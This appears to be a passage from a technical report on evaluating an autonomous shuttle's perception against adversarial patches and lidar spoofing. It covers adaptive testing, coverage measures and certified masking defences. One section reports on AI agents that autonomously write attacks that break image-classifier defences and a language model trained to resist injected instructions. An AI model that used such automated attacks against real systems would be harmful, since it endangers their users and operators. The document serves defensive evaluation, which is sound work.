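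Several quick checks can expose a broken attack. The attack should defeat the same model with the defence switched off. Extra search steps should not make it weaker, and an attack that follows the gradient should do better than random noise and at least as well as one that ignores the gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks and includes a threshold for the gap between attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

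Such screening ought to catch one result in the OpenPilot study. In a separate test on stop signs, Chen and colleagues found that random noise cut a detector's score to about 70%, while Auto-PGD, normally one of the strongest attacks, left it at 95%. They remark that Auto-PGD appears to have limited effect in this task. More likely, something was wrong with the attack, since a working search should not do worse than random noise. The 95% score is therefore weak evidence that the detector resists attack.

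### The record of broken defences

Adaptive evaluation became the norm in this field because it defeated so many published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. They reported defeating seven, six of them completely, though Carlini and colleagues later put the number at eight. The common flaw was gradient masking. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined from major conferences, even though the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. In total, Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

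Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to be instructive, not as a random sample. Nearly all of this history concerns small, invisible changes to ordinary photographs rather than stickers on a road. It does not establish the probability that the shuttle's defence is broken, but it gives an assessor good reason to discount any robustness figure that comes only from the defence's developers.

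Patch defences have done somewhat better so far. Adaptive attacks got past many of those that Zheng and colleagues tested, but one, PAD, held up well. Their explanation is that PAD relies on a large and complex model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. This is a little worrying because it describes an obstacle to the tester, and a better tester might find a way round it. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, during which the shuttle would travel some 170 metres.

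*AdROD* (2026) is a more encouraging case. It defends a driving detector by generating varied versions of the detection model, so that an attacker cannot fit a patch to a single one. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence's components raised the success rate only moderately. The same attack still produced working patches against the undefended model, so the attack itself worked. However, it became weaker when the attacker optimised the patch against more versions of the model, which should have made it stronger. The explanation in *AdROD* is that the versions are too varied for one patch to fool, but the search may instead have struggled because optimising against more versions is harder. An independent team could test which explanation is right.

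Some new defences are still published without an adaptive test. *AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks that inject signals into cameras, acknowledges that it assumes an attacker unaware of the detector. It argues that an adaptive attacker would need impractically precise sound or radio signals. That may be right, but a developer making a claim like the shuttle's would have to test the argument before relying on it.

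### How a high score and total failure coexist

The attacks in a fixed test suite, *F*, are a small part of *A*, the set of all attacks that the claim permits; coverage measures address how small. The most harmful attack in *F* can be no worse than the most harmful attack in *A*, so a suite gives only a lower bound on the danger, but the resilience claim needs an upper bound. Adaptive testing usually raises the lower bound a good deal, but it does not provide an upper bound either.

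Lyu and colleagues tested BEVFormer on their new pattern and on six patterns from earlier papers, exactly as published. With the six older patterns, the model scored between 0.559 and 0.601, against 0.618 in normal paint. Someone who tested it only on those six would therefore conclude that it keeps at least 90% of its performance under attack, but with the new pattern it keeps 31%. The difference was smaller on the street. When a full-size Audi was wrapped in the new pattern, BEVFormer missed the car in about 50% of the cases where it had detected it in normal paint, compared with 30% for the strongest of the older patterns.

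Phute and colleagues found a starker example in simulations at noon in clear weather. Two published patterns had no effect on the detector DETR, which scored a perfect 1.00, but a pattern the team designed against DETR reduced the score to 0.00. At night, a random pattern hid the car just as completely, which shows why a test suite needs controls.

Defences can widen the gap further. A designer may notice that known patches share some property, such as abrupt changes between pixels, and build a filter to remove anything that has it. The filter then does well on every suite of known patches, because their makers had no reason to avoid that property, but an attacker who knows about the filter does. On Zheng and colleagues' frozen images, a defence called NutNet came first of nine overall, raising average precision from 31% to 77%, while DIFFender came last at 56%. Yet DIFFender was less susceptible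 to adaptive attacks than NutNet. That advantage is uncertain because DIFFender works partly at random, and randomness can hinder an attacker's search for an effective patch without removing the weakness.

### Training on the suite

Training a model on attacked images often helps, but a good score afterwards on the same patches may mean only that the model has learned to recognise them. Lyu and colleagues retrained BEVFormer on 500 images of their camouflage, taken with different camera settings from the test images. Its score against that camouflage rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the level for a normally painted car. They describe this as substantially restored performance, but they did not report designing a new camouflage against the retrained model, so the result shows robustness only to the camouflage used in training.

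Training on one attack can make a model worse at resisting others. When Chen and colleagues trained their stop-sign detector on sticker-style attacks, it scored 41% against a simple gradient attack, compared with 73% without that training. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results. In the distance-estimation task, the mixture cut the 34.45-metre error to 5.84 metres, but under plain random noise, the retrained model's estimates for cars more than 60 metres away were still wrong by an average of 43 metres. All these tests reused attacks from a fixed collection, and the study reports no new attacks designed against the retrained models.

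REAP contains a hint of the same problem. The adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch on them, as if the patch helped it find the sign. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to some of the patches, learning their particular features instead of a general resistance. They then tried a stronger attack, which makes a separate patch for each sign. On the simpler version of the suite, this attack succeeded 2.7% of the time against the same DINO and 16% of the time against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, up from 5.1% for Faster R-CNN with one patch per class. They call these figures upper bounds for every kind of attacker they considered. That is too strong, because failing to find a better patch doesn't prove that none exists, and they themselves ask for more research before anyone fully trusts the result.

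Training on suite data can also produce some resistance to patches outside the training set. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their images and tested them on two kinds of patch left out of the training data. On one kind, a defence called SAC improved from 4% to 71%, while another, Adyolo, improved from 18% to only 22%. Results on left-out patches are much stronger evidence of robustness than results on patches from the training set, although none of the left-out patches was an adaptive attack on the retrained defence.

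Repeated use of a test suite can make its scores misleading even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of the software on a hidden set of 200 images, and every version has a true detection rate of 90%. If the errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one version will score 95% or more by luck. The developer then ships that version and reports that it passed a test on unseen images, although its true detection rate is still 90%.

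### AI agents that write attacks

If adaptive attacks are the better test, the effort they take matters, and AI agents may reduce it. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether an agent can carry out such attacks on its own. It contains 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images slightly so that the classifier misclassifies them. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

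*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), in the version that appeared at a conference in July 2025, reported that its strongest combination of AI agents broke 37% of published defences and 87% of teaching ones. Those agents are well over a year old, so 37% is best treated as a minimum. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. It got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22 and successfully attacked 11. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the AI model.

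The later agents in *Claudini* (2026) had access to more than thirty existing attack programs for language models, and they wrote, tested and revised new ones without human help. Against a model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in text, the best new program succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known techniques. *Claudini* argues that any defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated attack.

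Much of the approach used to attack language models should transfer to patches for the shuttle, because a computer can score a simulated patch as quickly as a string of text. The difference is that attacks on language models search over words, while a patch has to work when it is printed, in sunlight and from different angles. Attackers can rent the same agents, so a developer who has not tried a few dollars' worth of automated attacks on the shuttle's perception system should assume that somebody else will try them.

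### The case for fixed suites

Defenders of fixed suites have a fair complaint that adaptive tests take a long time and that the results depend heavily on who runs them. Lyu and colleagues needed around 20 hours on a high-end processor to produce one pattern, and had to design the objective first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that the best approach with image models is usually for a person to write code that searches for the attack, whereas with language models, skilled people working by hand still succeed where automated attacks have failed. Two competent teams can therefore reach different verdicts on the same shuttle, which gives a developer who wants a good result an incentive to hire the weaker team.

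Repeating somebody else's evaluation is also hard. Carlini and colleagues took 211 papers on defences whose code had been published, and after a few hours' manual effort on each, they could run the defences from only 46. An authority cannot compare ten vehicle models, or check this year's version against last year's, using bespoke investigations that nobody can rerun. A fixed suite at least applies the same tests to every vehicle, and a vehicle that fails on well-known patches has a problem whatever its maker says about adaptive attackers.

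These are good arguments for keeping suites, but a suite score still isn't evidence about an attacker who adapts. Publishing the attack code, objective and computing budget would also reduce the difficulty, because another team could then start from the earlier attack and try to improve it.

### Dividing the work

It makes sense to test every new version of the shuttle's software on the frozen suite and a set of natural corruptions. The developer should look at the result for each attack separately, because the average can rise from 96% to 97% even as a poster attack that used to fail begins to succeed every time. The developer should not release a version in which that happens.

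REAP suggests a useful middle level between fixed test suites and adaptive attacks. The developer keeps the scenes and the method of drawing patches into them fixed, but a standard program designs new patches against each version of the perception system. This takes perhaps a day of computing, requires no specialist, and catches a defence that only recognises old patches. AI agents could take the next step by reading a new defence's code and adjusting the attack's objective to include that defence.

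Human specialists should then concentrate on the cases where the other tests are likely to mislead. They are needed before the shuttle first carries passengers, after any substantial change to the detection models or defences, and when researchers publish a new type of attack. They should print their strongest patches and try them on the track, since a patch that works digitally may fail once printed. An annual exercise would also make sense even if nothing on the shuttle has changed, because attackers will have changed their methods.

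Once the developer has fixed the weakness behind a successful attack, the attack goes into the suite with several variations on it. The test team should hide some of the variations from the people who train the models, limit how often anyone sees the score on them, and replace them once they have been used to choose between versions. In the track test described earlier, spoofing cut the shuttle's stopping margin from 6 metres to 1.5. The developer can record the lidar data from those runs and replay it to every later version to check whether an update has made that attack more effective. The recording cannot respond to the fix as the person operating the spoofer would, so it does not replace another track test.

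## Measures of how much has been tested

The shuttle's developer can always run another test, with a new poster or in different light, so a safety case needs an argument that the testing was enough. Coverage measures are one way to make that argument. The developer lists what the tests should exercise and reports the share they reached.

Programmers already do this with code coverage, the share of a program's statements that ran during testing. A statement that never ran could contain any mistake, so coverage of 60% is a clear warning. Coverage of 100% is less informative, because a statement can work on the test data and fail on other data. An argument from coverage therefore depends on two claims, that the tests reached everything on the list and that the list contains everything that matters. The percentage is evidence only for the first claim. For the shuttle, the list could consist of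 parts of a neural network, driving conditions or attacks.

### Coverage inside the network

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same code processes every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. What changes from image to image is which neurons respond. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a result. Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate. For a set of neurons *N*, a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*,

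NC(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for at least one", a slip that later papers copied.

Their example is a network of eight neurons that tells cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 87.5%. Coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

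Pei and colleagues also used coverage to search for errors. Their program alters an image until several networks trained for the same task disagree, while also trying to activate idle neurons. It found thousands of errors, including a steering network that turned towards a guard rail when the program darkened a photograph. Because the program pursued both goals at once, the errors alone do not show which goal was responsible for finding them, although results like this made high coverage look like the mark of a good test.

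Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, thought that coverage-guided tests found errors because they searched specifically for inputs that fool a network. In their preliminary experiments, such inputs were spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into cells, so a search for them should succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

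Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test. They modified two standard attack methods to activate more neurons, generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer cars, and checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the networks more often. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. They concluded that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. At the very least, a suite's neuron coverage is almost useless for predicting how many errors it will find. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about several refinements of the measure.

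Some later measures record more than whether a neuron responded. A prominent one, NLC, measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and how much they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing, and that adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard sets of images, NLC varied by up to 10.42%.

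A result from language models suggests that coverage rises mostly because inputs are new, whether or not the model gets them wrong. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transformers, an architecture that some newer camera detectors also use. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise.

Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tested whether coverage could help during training. In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, they trained networks to use the full range of each neuron's output. On photographs of house numbers, this raised accuracy under PGD, a strong gradient attack, from 24% to 47%, while ordinary adversarial training raised it to 88%. Under another attack, designed to increase coverage, the coverage-trained network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 71% for the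 network without this training.

The case for using coverage to generate new tests is stronger. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. The two kinds of search may therefore find different errors, and a test team could reasonably use both.

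### Coverage of conditions

The shuttle's track tests might vary six factors: the sun's position, the shuttle's speed, the type of parked car, the poster's design, the poster's position and the spoofer's position. With five values for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all would take more than 300 eight-hour days.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for a few factors at a time. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. A list of tests with this property is called a covering array. In an example from NIST, five tests cover every pair of values for a program with four on-off settings, which has 16 possible combinations.

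For the shuttle, any two factors have 25 pairs of values, and each run can include only one of them, so the developer needs at least 25 runs. With six factors, 25 runs are also enough. The developer can number each factor's values from 0 to 4 and give each run a different pair of numbers *a* and *b* from that range. They then set the six factors to *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The values of any two factors determine *a* and *b*, so no two runs share a pair of values for the same two factors, and the 25 runs cover every pair exactly once. A seventh factor raises the minimum to 29, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

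The argument for testing combinations of only a few factors is based on records of ordinary software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that pairwise testing could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device cases, and that no recorded failure of a web browser or web server needed more than six conditions. For the server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 70% of failures needed at most two conditions, so pairwise testing alone was not enough. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, and describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

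Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three conditions together. For example, the shuttle might overlook a car only when the car is silver, the sun is low behind it and a poster is on its left. The six factors have 2,500 three-way combinations of values and the 25 runs include 500 of them, so the plan has a four-in-five chance of missing the combination that causes the failure. Tests can cover combinations of more factors, but this soon requires many more runs.

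| What the runs cover | Fewest runs | Eight-hour days at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | 0.5 |
| Every combination of three factors | 125 | 2.6 |
| Every combination of four | 625 | 13 |
| Every combination of five | 3,125 | 65 |
| All six factors | 15,625 | 326 |

Even the last row allows only one run per combination. If the shuttle hits a silver car in low sun one time in ten, a single run of that combination will probably not show the problem.

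The poster's design is harder to cover. "Poster design" has five values only because the testers used five posters. A poster printed as a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 factors, and an attack may depend on thousands of them at once. The records from browsers and medical devices concern accidental faults, so they are not evidence that testing combinations of six factors is enough when somebody has designed the input to cause a failure.

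Combinatorial coverage is still useful for the sun's position, the shuttle's speed and the type of car. Without it, a developer could run every test at noon with the same car. An attacker who knows that a poster works only in low sun can wait until evening.

### Coverage of attacks

A developer can also list the attacks in a matrix organized by sensor, attack class, attacker knowledge and driving situation. The example below uses invented entries for the shuttle. Each cell gives the attacker's knowledge in the most demanding test so far and the location of that test.

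| Attack and target | Straight approach | Approach round a bend | Car half hidden by a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster against the camera | Full knowledge, track | Full knowledge, simulator | No knowledge, simulator |
| Spoofer against the lidar | Full knowledge, track | Untested | Full knowledge, simulator |
| Foil-backed poster against the radar | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Poster and spoofer together against camera and lidar | Untested | Untested | Untested |

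The track exercise described earlier, with its 14 posters and 5 spoofing attacks, fills only two of the twelve cells. The resilience claim covers an attacker who uses a poster and a spoofer at the same time, but nobody has tested that combination in any driving situation. The claim's wording is unclear for the radar row, where the developer has to decide whether a poster backed with metal foil counts as printed material.

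Published research has similar gaps. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) classifies 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception: 17 of cameras, 17 of lidar, 7 of radar and 7 of systems that fuse several sensors. Attacks that need no inside knowledge mostly target cameras, while those on lidar and radar tend to assume full knowledge. The shuttle's claim already covers attackers with full knowledge, so the shortage of studies on fused sensors matters more to its developer. To explore that shortage, Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with lidar spoofing to create a convincing false object.

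Empty cells are useful for choosing the next test, but the percentage of filled cells means little. The shuttle's matrix is 42% full, but that figure would rise to 56% with no new tests if the developer decided that foil is not printed material and deleted the radar row. A cell also counts as filled however little effort went into the test, so each entry should refer to the full test report.

The rows of the matrix can only contain attacks that somebody has thought of. After the lidar bench tests of 2015, a developer would have included false objects but might easily have left out the removal of real ones, which later proved harder to prevent. A developer can reduce such gaps by starting from physics instead of published papers, and asking how an attacker could add to, block, delay or distort the energy that each sensor receives. That approach would have suggested removal attacks early on.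 The list may still be incomplete, though, and the developer cannot know what fraction of all possible attacks it contains.

### Random trials and the rule of three

Random sampling appears to avoid the need for a list. Suppose the shuttle makes 300 approaches to a parked car, with the poster's design and position drawn at random each time, and never hits the car. The bound used earlier for failed attacks comes from setting the chance of a clean result equal to 0.05. If the runs are independent and *p* is the chance of a hit on each, that gives:

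(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

If no run produces a hit, the 95% upper bound on the true hit rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, or 1% for 300 runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most about 5% of 300-run tests would produce no hits. A single hit in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

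As with fleet records, the bound applies only to situations like those sampled, and an attacker can choose a situation that random sampling would almost never produce.

If exactly one of 10,000 possible poster arrangements makes the shuttle hit the car every time and the others never do, the hit rate over random arrangements is 0.01%, which is below the 1% bound, and 300 random runs have a 97% chance of producing no hits. An attacker who knows the right arrangement still succeeds on every attempt. The 300 runs limit only the average of P(hit | *a*), but the resilience claim is about its largest value.

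With only 10,000 arrangements, the developer could find the dangerous one by making enough runs. But a poster made of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Random sampling can't cover that many, but an attacker can search by following the gradient instead. In Piat and colleagues' experiments, the untreated house-number network was 95% accurate both on clean images and under random noise, but only 24% accurate under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient.

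The developer cannot apply the rule to attackers, because that would require a random sample of 300 from everyone who will ever attack the shuttle, and nobody can draw that sample. The attackers would also not be independent, since they copy whatever works.

### What to write in the safety case

A coverage figure can support a statement about the tests, such as this one:

> In 125 runs on the software version now in service, the shuttle never hit the parked car. The runs covered every combination of the five listed values for every set of three of the six listed factors.

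That addresses the suspicion that the testers tried only easy conditions. It does not cover posters that nobody designed, or factor values between those tested. The assessor should also ask who chose the factors, and whether anyone removed a value after seeing the results.

The untested combinations deserve as much space as the coverage percentage. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* notes that nobody has shown the software to be correct for these combinations, and suggests using the size of the untested portion to help estimate the remaining risk. That is sensible for accidental faults, but when an attacker is involved, a small gap can be as dangerous as a large one. The developer should therefore treat each relevant gap as a possible defeater. For the untested spoofing attack on a bend, for example, the developer should run a track test, choose a route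 without bends, or explain why the bend makes no difference.

Neuron coverage is best left out of the argument, because even 100% coverage would not resolve any particular doubt about an attacker. The matrix's empty row for a poster and a spoofer used together belongs in the argument, even if it is awkward for the developer. The claim explicitly covers that attack, and testing other attacks in the matrix does not make up for never having tried it.

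## Mathematical guarantees against bounded attacks

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a defined set alters the software's output for a given input. It can therefore put an upper bound on the danger, which adaptive testing cannot do because nobody can test every possible poster. But researchers have to define the set exactly, and the sets they can handle are much narrower than the range of physical attacks the claim covers.

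Most certificates against printed patches cover a similar set of attacks. The attacker picks one region of the image, up to a fixed size, and can set the pixels inside it to any values but cannot change any outside it. The attacker may know everything about the defence.

### The masking argument

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) relies on the fact that a patch has no effect when covered. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence makes many copies of the picture, each with a blank rectangle, or mask, in a different place. It spaces the masks so that wherever a permitted patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. An ordinary classifier, a model that gives each picture one label, then labels every copy. Choosing which label to trust is the hard part.

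Suppose a picture of a parked car is 10 columns wide and a patch can be up to 2 columns wide. Three masks are enough if A hides columns 1–4, B hides 4–7 and C hides 7–10. Because neighbouring masks share a column, at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. In general, if the masks start *s* columns apart and the patch is up to *p* columns wide, each mask must be *p* + *s* − 1 columns wide, which here is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

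To certify the picture, the developer takes it without a patch and covers it with A, B, C, A and B, A and C, and B and C. If the classifier answers "car" all six times, the certificate holds. When the shuttle later processes a picture, PatchCleanser follows three rules:

1. If the labels under all the single masks agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy with a minority label and add every mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
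3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

Now an attacker puts a patch on columns 5 and 6 to make the classifier output "road". Mask B hides the patch, so the label under B is still "car", but the attacker may control the labels under A and C. If both become "road", then "car" is the minority label. Adding a second mask to the copy under B still gives "car", because the developer has already checked those combinations, so the defence returns "car". If only the label under A becomes "road", the defence adds B to that copy and the label changes back to "car". "Road" therefore fails the second rule, and the defence returns the majority label, "car".

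The same reasoning works for any number of masks, whatever the attacker prints. A wrong label cannot be unanimous, because one mask hides the patch. It cannot pass as a minority label, because the second round includes that mask. It cannot be chosen as the majority label, because the right label would then be in the minority and would already have passed.

### Accuracy and running time

PatchCleanser normally uses a 6 by 6 grid of masks, so there are 666 single masks and pairs of masks to check for each picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass every check, and clean accuracy is the share that the defended classifier labels correctly without an attack. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best undefended classifier in the study was 84.8% accurate on ImageNet.

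| Patches the attacker may use | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 pictures. The defence lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but more than a third of the pictures have no certificate even against a 2% square. Some of those may still be safe, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the task, and reached 96.4% against the 2% square on ten easily distinguished categories.

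With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per picture, during which the shuttle would travel 3.8 metres. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Progress on the 62.1% figure is hard to judge. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% with a single round of masks, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier method they cite for this type of network. Their proof shows that at least six masks hide any permitted patch, but not that their voting rule then returns the right label. The rule accepts a label that appears exactly six times, so an attacker might defeat it by producing six votes for a wrong label and seven for the right one. The single round may not save computation either, since the formula in *CertMask* gives 1,176 masks for these settings. An assessor shouldn't rely on the 75.5%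 until somebody completes the proof.

### Traffic signs

Driving data can be much harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of each picture. It certified only 1.7% of them with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one.

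Speed-limit signs differ only in the digits at the centre, and a mask big enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits. The small network mislabelled about 3% of signs when the mask was at the edge of the picture and 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit pictures passed. Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on pictures covered with pairs of the defence's own masks. The proof still held, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%.

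The improvement comes with more errors when there is no attack. The larger network mislabelled 0.8% of clean signs with normal training and no defence, but 6.3% with the new training and the defence. The permitted patch is also small. If a 60-centimetre sign fills the picture, the patch is about 9 centimetres across, whereas the smallest patch in the REAP test suite was 25 centimetres.

### Finding objects as well as naming them

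A classifier only names what is in a picture, but a detector must also find each object and draw a box around it, and the shuttle's attacker wants it to miss the parked car. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to this problem. It divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this for the other side, producing 120 masked pictures in total. If a poster covers the left part of a car, one of the lines should pass just to the right of the poster, so that blanking out the left side removes the poster and leaves the rest of the car visible.

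The same car may turn up in dozens of masked pictures, so the software discards duplicates by dropping a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full picture. An attacker could try to create a decoy box that makes the software drop the real one. Suppose the real box has area *M*, of which *E* lies outside the car, and the car's true box has area *G*. Any decoy that removes the real box must cover more than (0.6*M* − *E*)/*G* of the car. If that number is above zero, the output always includes a box labelled "car" that overlaps the car.

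Certified recall is the share of all objects for which this guarantee holds against every permitted patch position. The table gives results for a 1% square patch on KITTI (driving pictures) and VOC (everyday photographs).

| Position of the patch | KITTI | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Over the object | 10.3% | 18.0% |

Without an attack, the defence barely affected the detector's average precision on KITTI, which fell from 93.2% to 92.9%. The last row is the relevant one for the shuttle, because its attacker may attach sheets to the parked car. Certified recall there is 10.3%, so an attacker who succeeded on every uncertified picture would hide about 90% of the cars. In the simplified calculation at the start, an attack that hid the car in 90% of scans caused a collision on about 19 approaches in 20. That is too pessimistic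 as a forecast, because the proof covers an attacker who can use a new patch with perfect colours in every frame, while a printed poster stays the same. Even so, a certified recall of 10.3% is clearly too low to support a claim that such an attack "cannot" succeed.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a box counts as a detection even if it touches only one corner of the car or fills the whole picture. The shuttle can't work out the car's distance from either box. Xiang and colleagues suggest requiring more overlap between the box and the object for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. When they averaged certified recall over a range of overlap requirements, the VOC figure for patches over the object fell from 18.0% to 4.35%.

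Speed is less of an obstacle here. Eight graphics processors took 40 milliseconds per picture with 10 lines in each direction and smaller pictures. One processor took 771 milliseconds per full-size picture.

More recent certificates have covered other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, but these labels do not locate objects. For lidar, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) cites PointGuard, a provable defence for classifying 3D point clouds. Finding a car among all the points in a street is a different task, and recent studies of 3D detection such as *ATLAS* (2026) rely on simulated attacks. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also relies on simulated attacks, the least effective of which typically reduced performance by less than 2.6%. A certificate would have to cover stronger attacks too, and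 allow for thousands of changed points, since the improved spoofer of 2023 could add more than 6,000.

### What the set leaves out

A printed sheet has a fixed size in metres, but the proofs cover only patches that fill up to a set share of the picture. Suppose the shuttle's camera has a 60-degree horizontal view and a widescreen picture. A one-square-metre poster facing the camera fills 1% of the picture at about 11.5 metres and 2% at about 8 metres, which is roughly the shuttle's stopping distance. A certificate for 1% patches therefore doesn't apply when the poster is closer than 11.5 metres. But at 40 metres, the parked car fills only about 0.2% of the picture, so a 1% patch could cover it completely and no detector could pass. ObjectSeeker's masks do not depend on the patch size, so a developer could certify each test picture for the share of it that a real poster would fill at the distance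 shown.

The shuttle's claim sets no limit on the number of posters either. PatchCleanser can handle two patches, but the developer then has to check every combination of up to four masks. With the same 36 masks, that takes 66,711 checks per picture, instead of 666 for one patch.

Each certificate also covers a single picture. A certified accuracy of 60% describes a set of test pictures with known labels, and is weak evidence about performance on a new street unless the test pictures resemble it. PatchCleanser's check also cannot simply run in the shuttle, where nobody knows the right label or whether a patch is already present. The obvious substitute is to require every masked label to match the unmasked one. After a successful attack, at least one masked label will differ, because the unmasked label is wrong and the mask over the patch restores the right one.

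*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using up to four masks at a time and treating clean and patched pictures differently. It achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. It still assumes that a picture contains at most one patch.

A weaker kind of certificate, which is easier to achieve, guarantees only a warning when a patch has changed the label. Xiang and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this kind on ImageNet, where its certified accuracy reached 74.3% against a 2% patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later extended such guarantees to some images that the classifier mislabels. But *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that these defences often have to use a fallback. The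 shuttle's fallback would probably be to stop, so an attacker could immobilise it with a sticker.

Most other physical attacks fall outside the set that a patch guarantee covers. A projector can change pixels across the whole scene, a laser can disrupt the camera's exposure, and lidar spoofing doesn't involve the camera. Even a glossy poster that reflects the sun into the lens may violate the assumption that pixels outside the patch stay unchanged.

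### Why certificates are still worth having

A sound certificate holds against every attack in the set it covers, including patches designed later, whether by a person or an AI agent. Test results can quickly become outdated, as they did when a new pulse pattern defeated two lidars that had largely resisted the removal attack of 2023. With a certificate, the assessor also does not have to judge how skilled the testers were.

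For the traffic-sign network, the developer could write:

For 60% of the 2,000 test pictures, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the picture can change the label the software returns.

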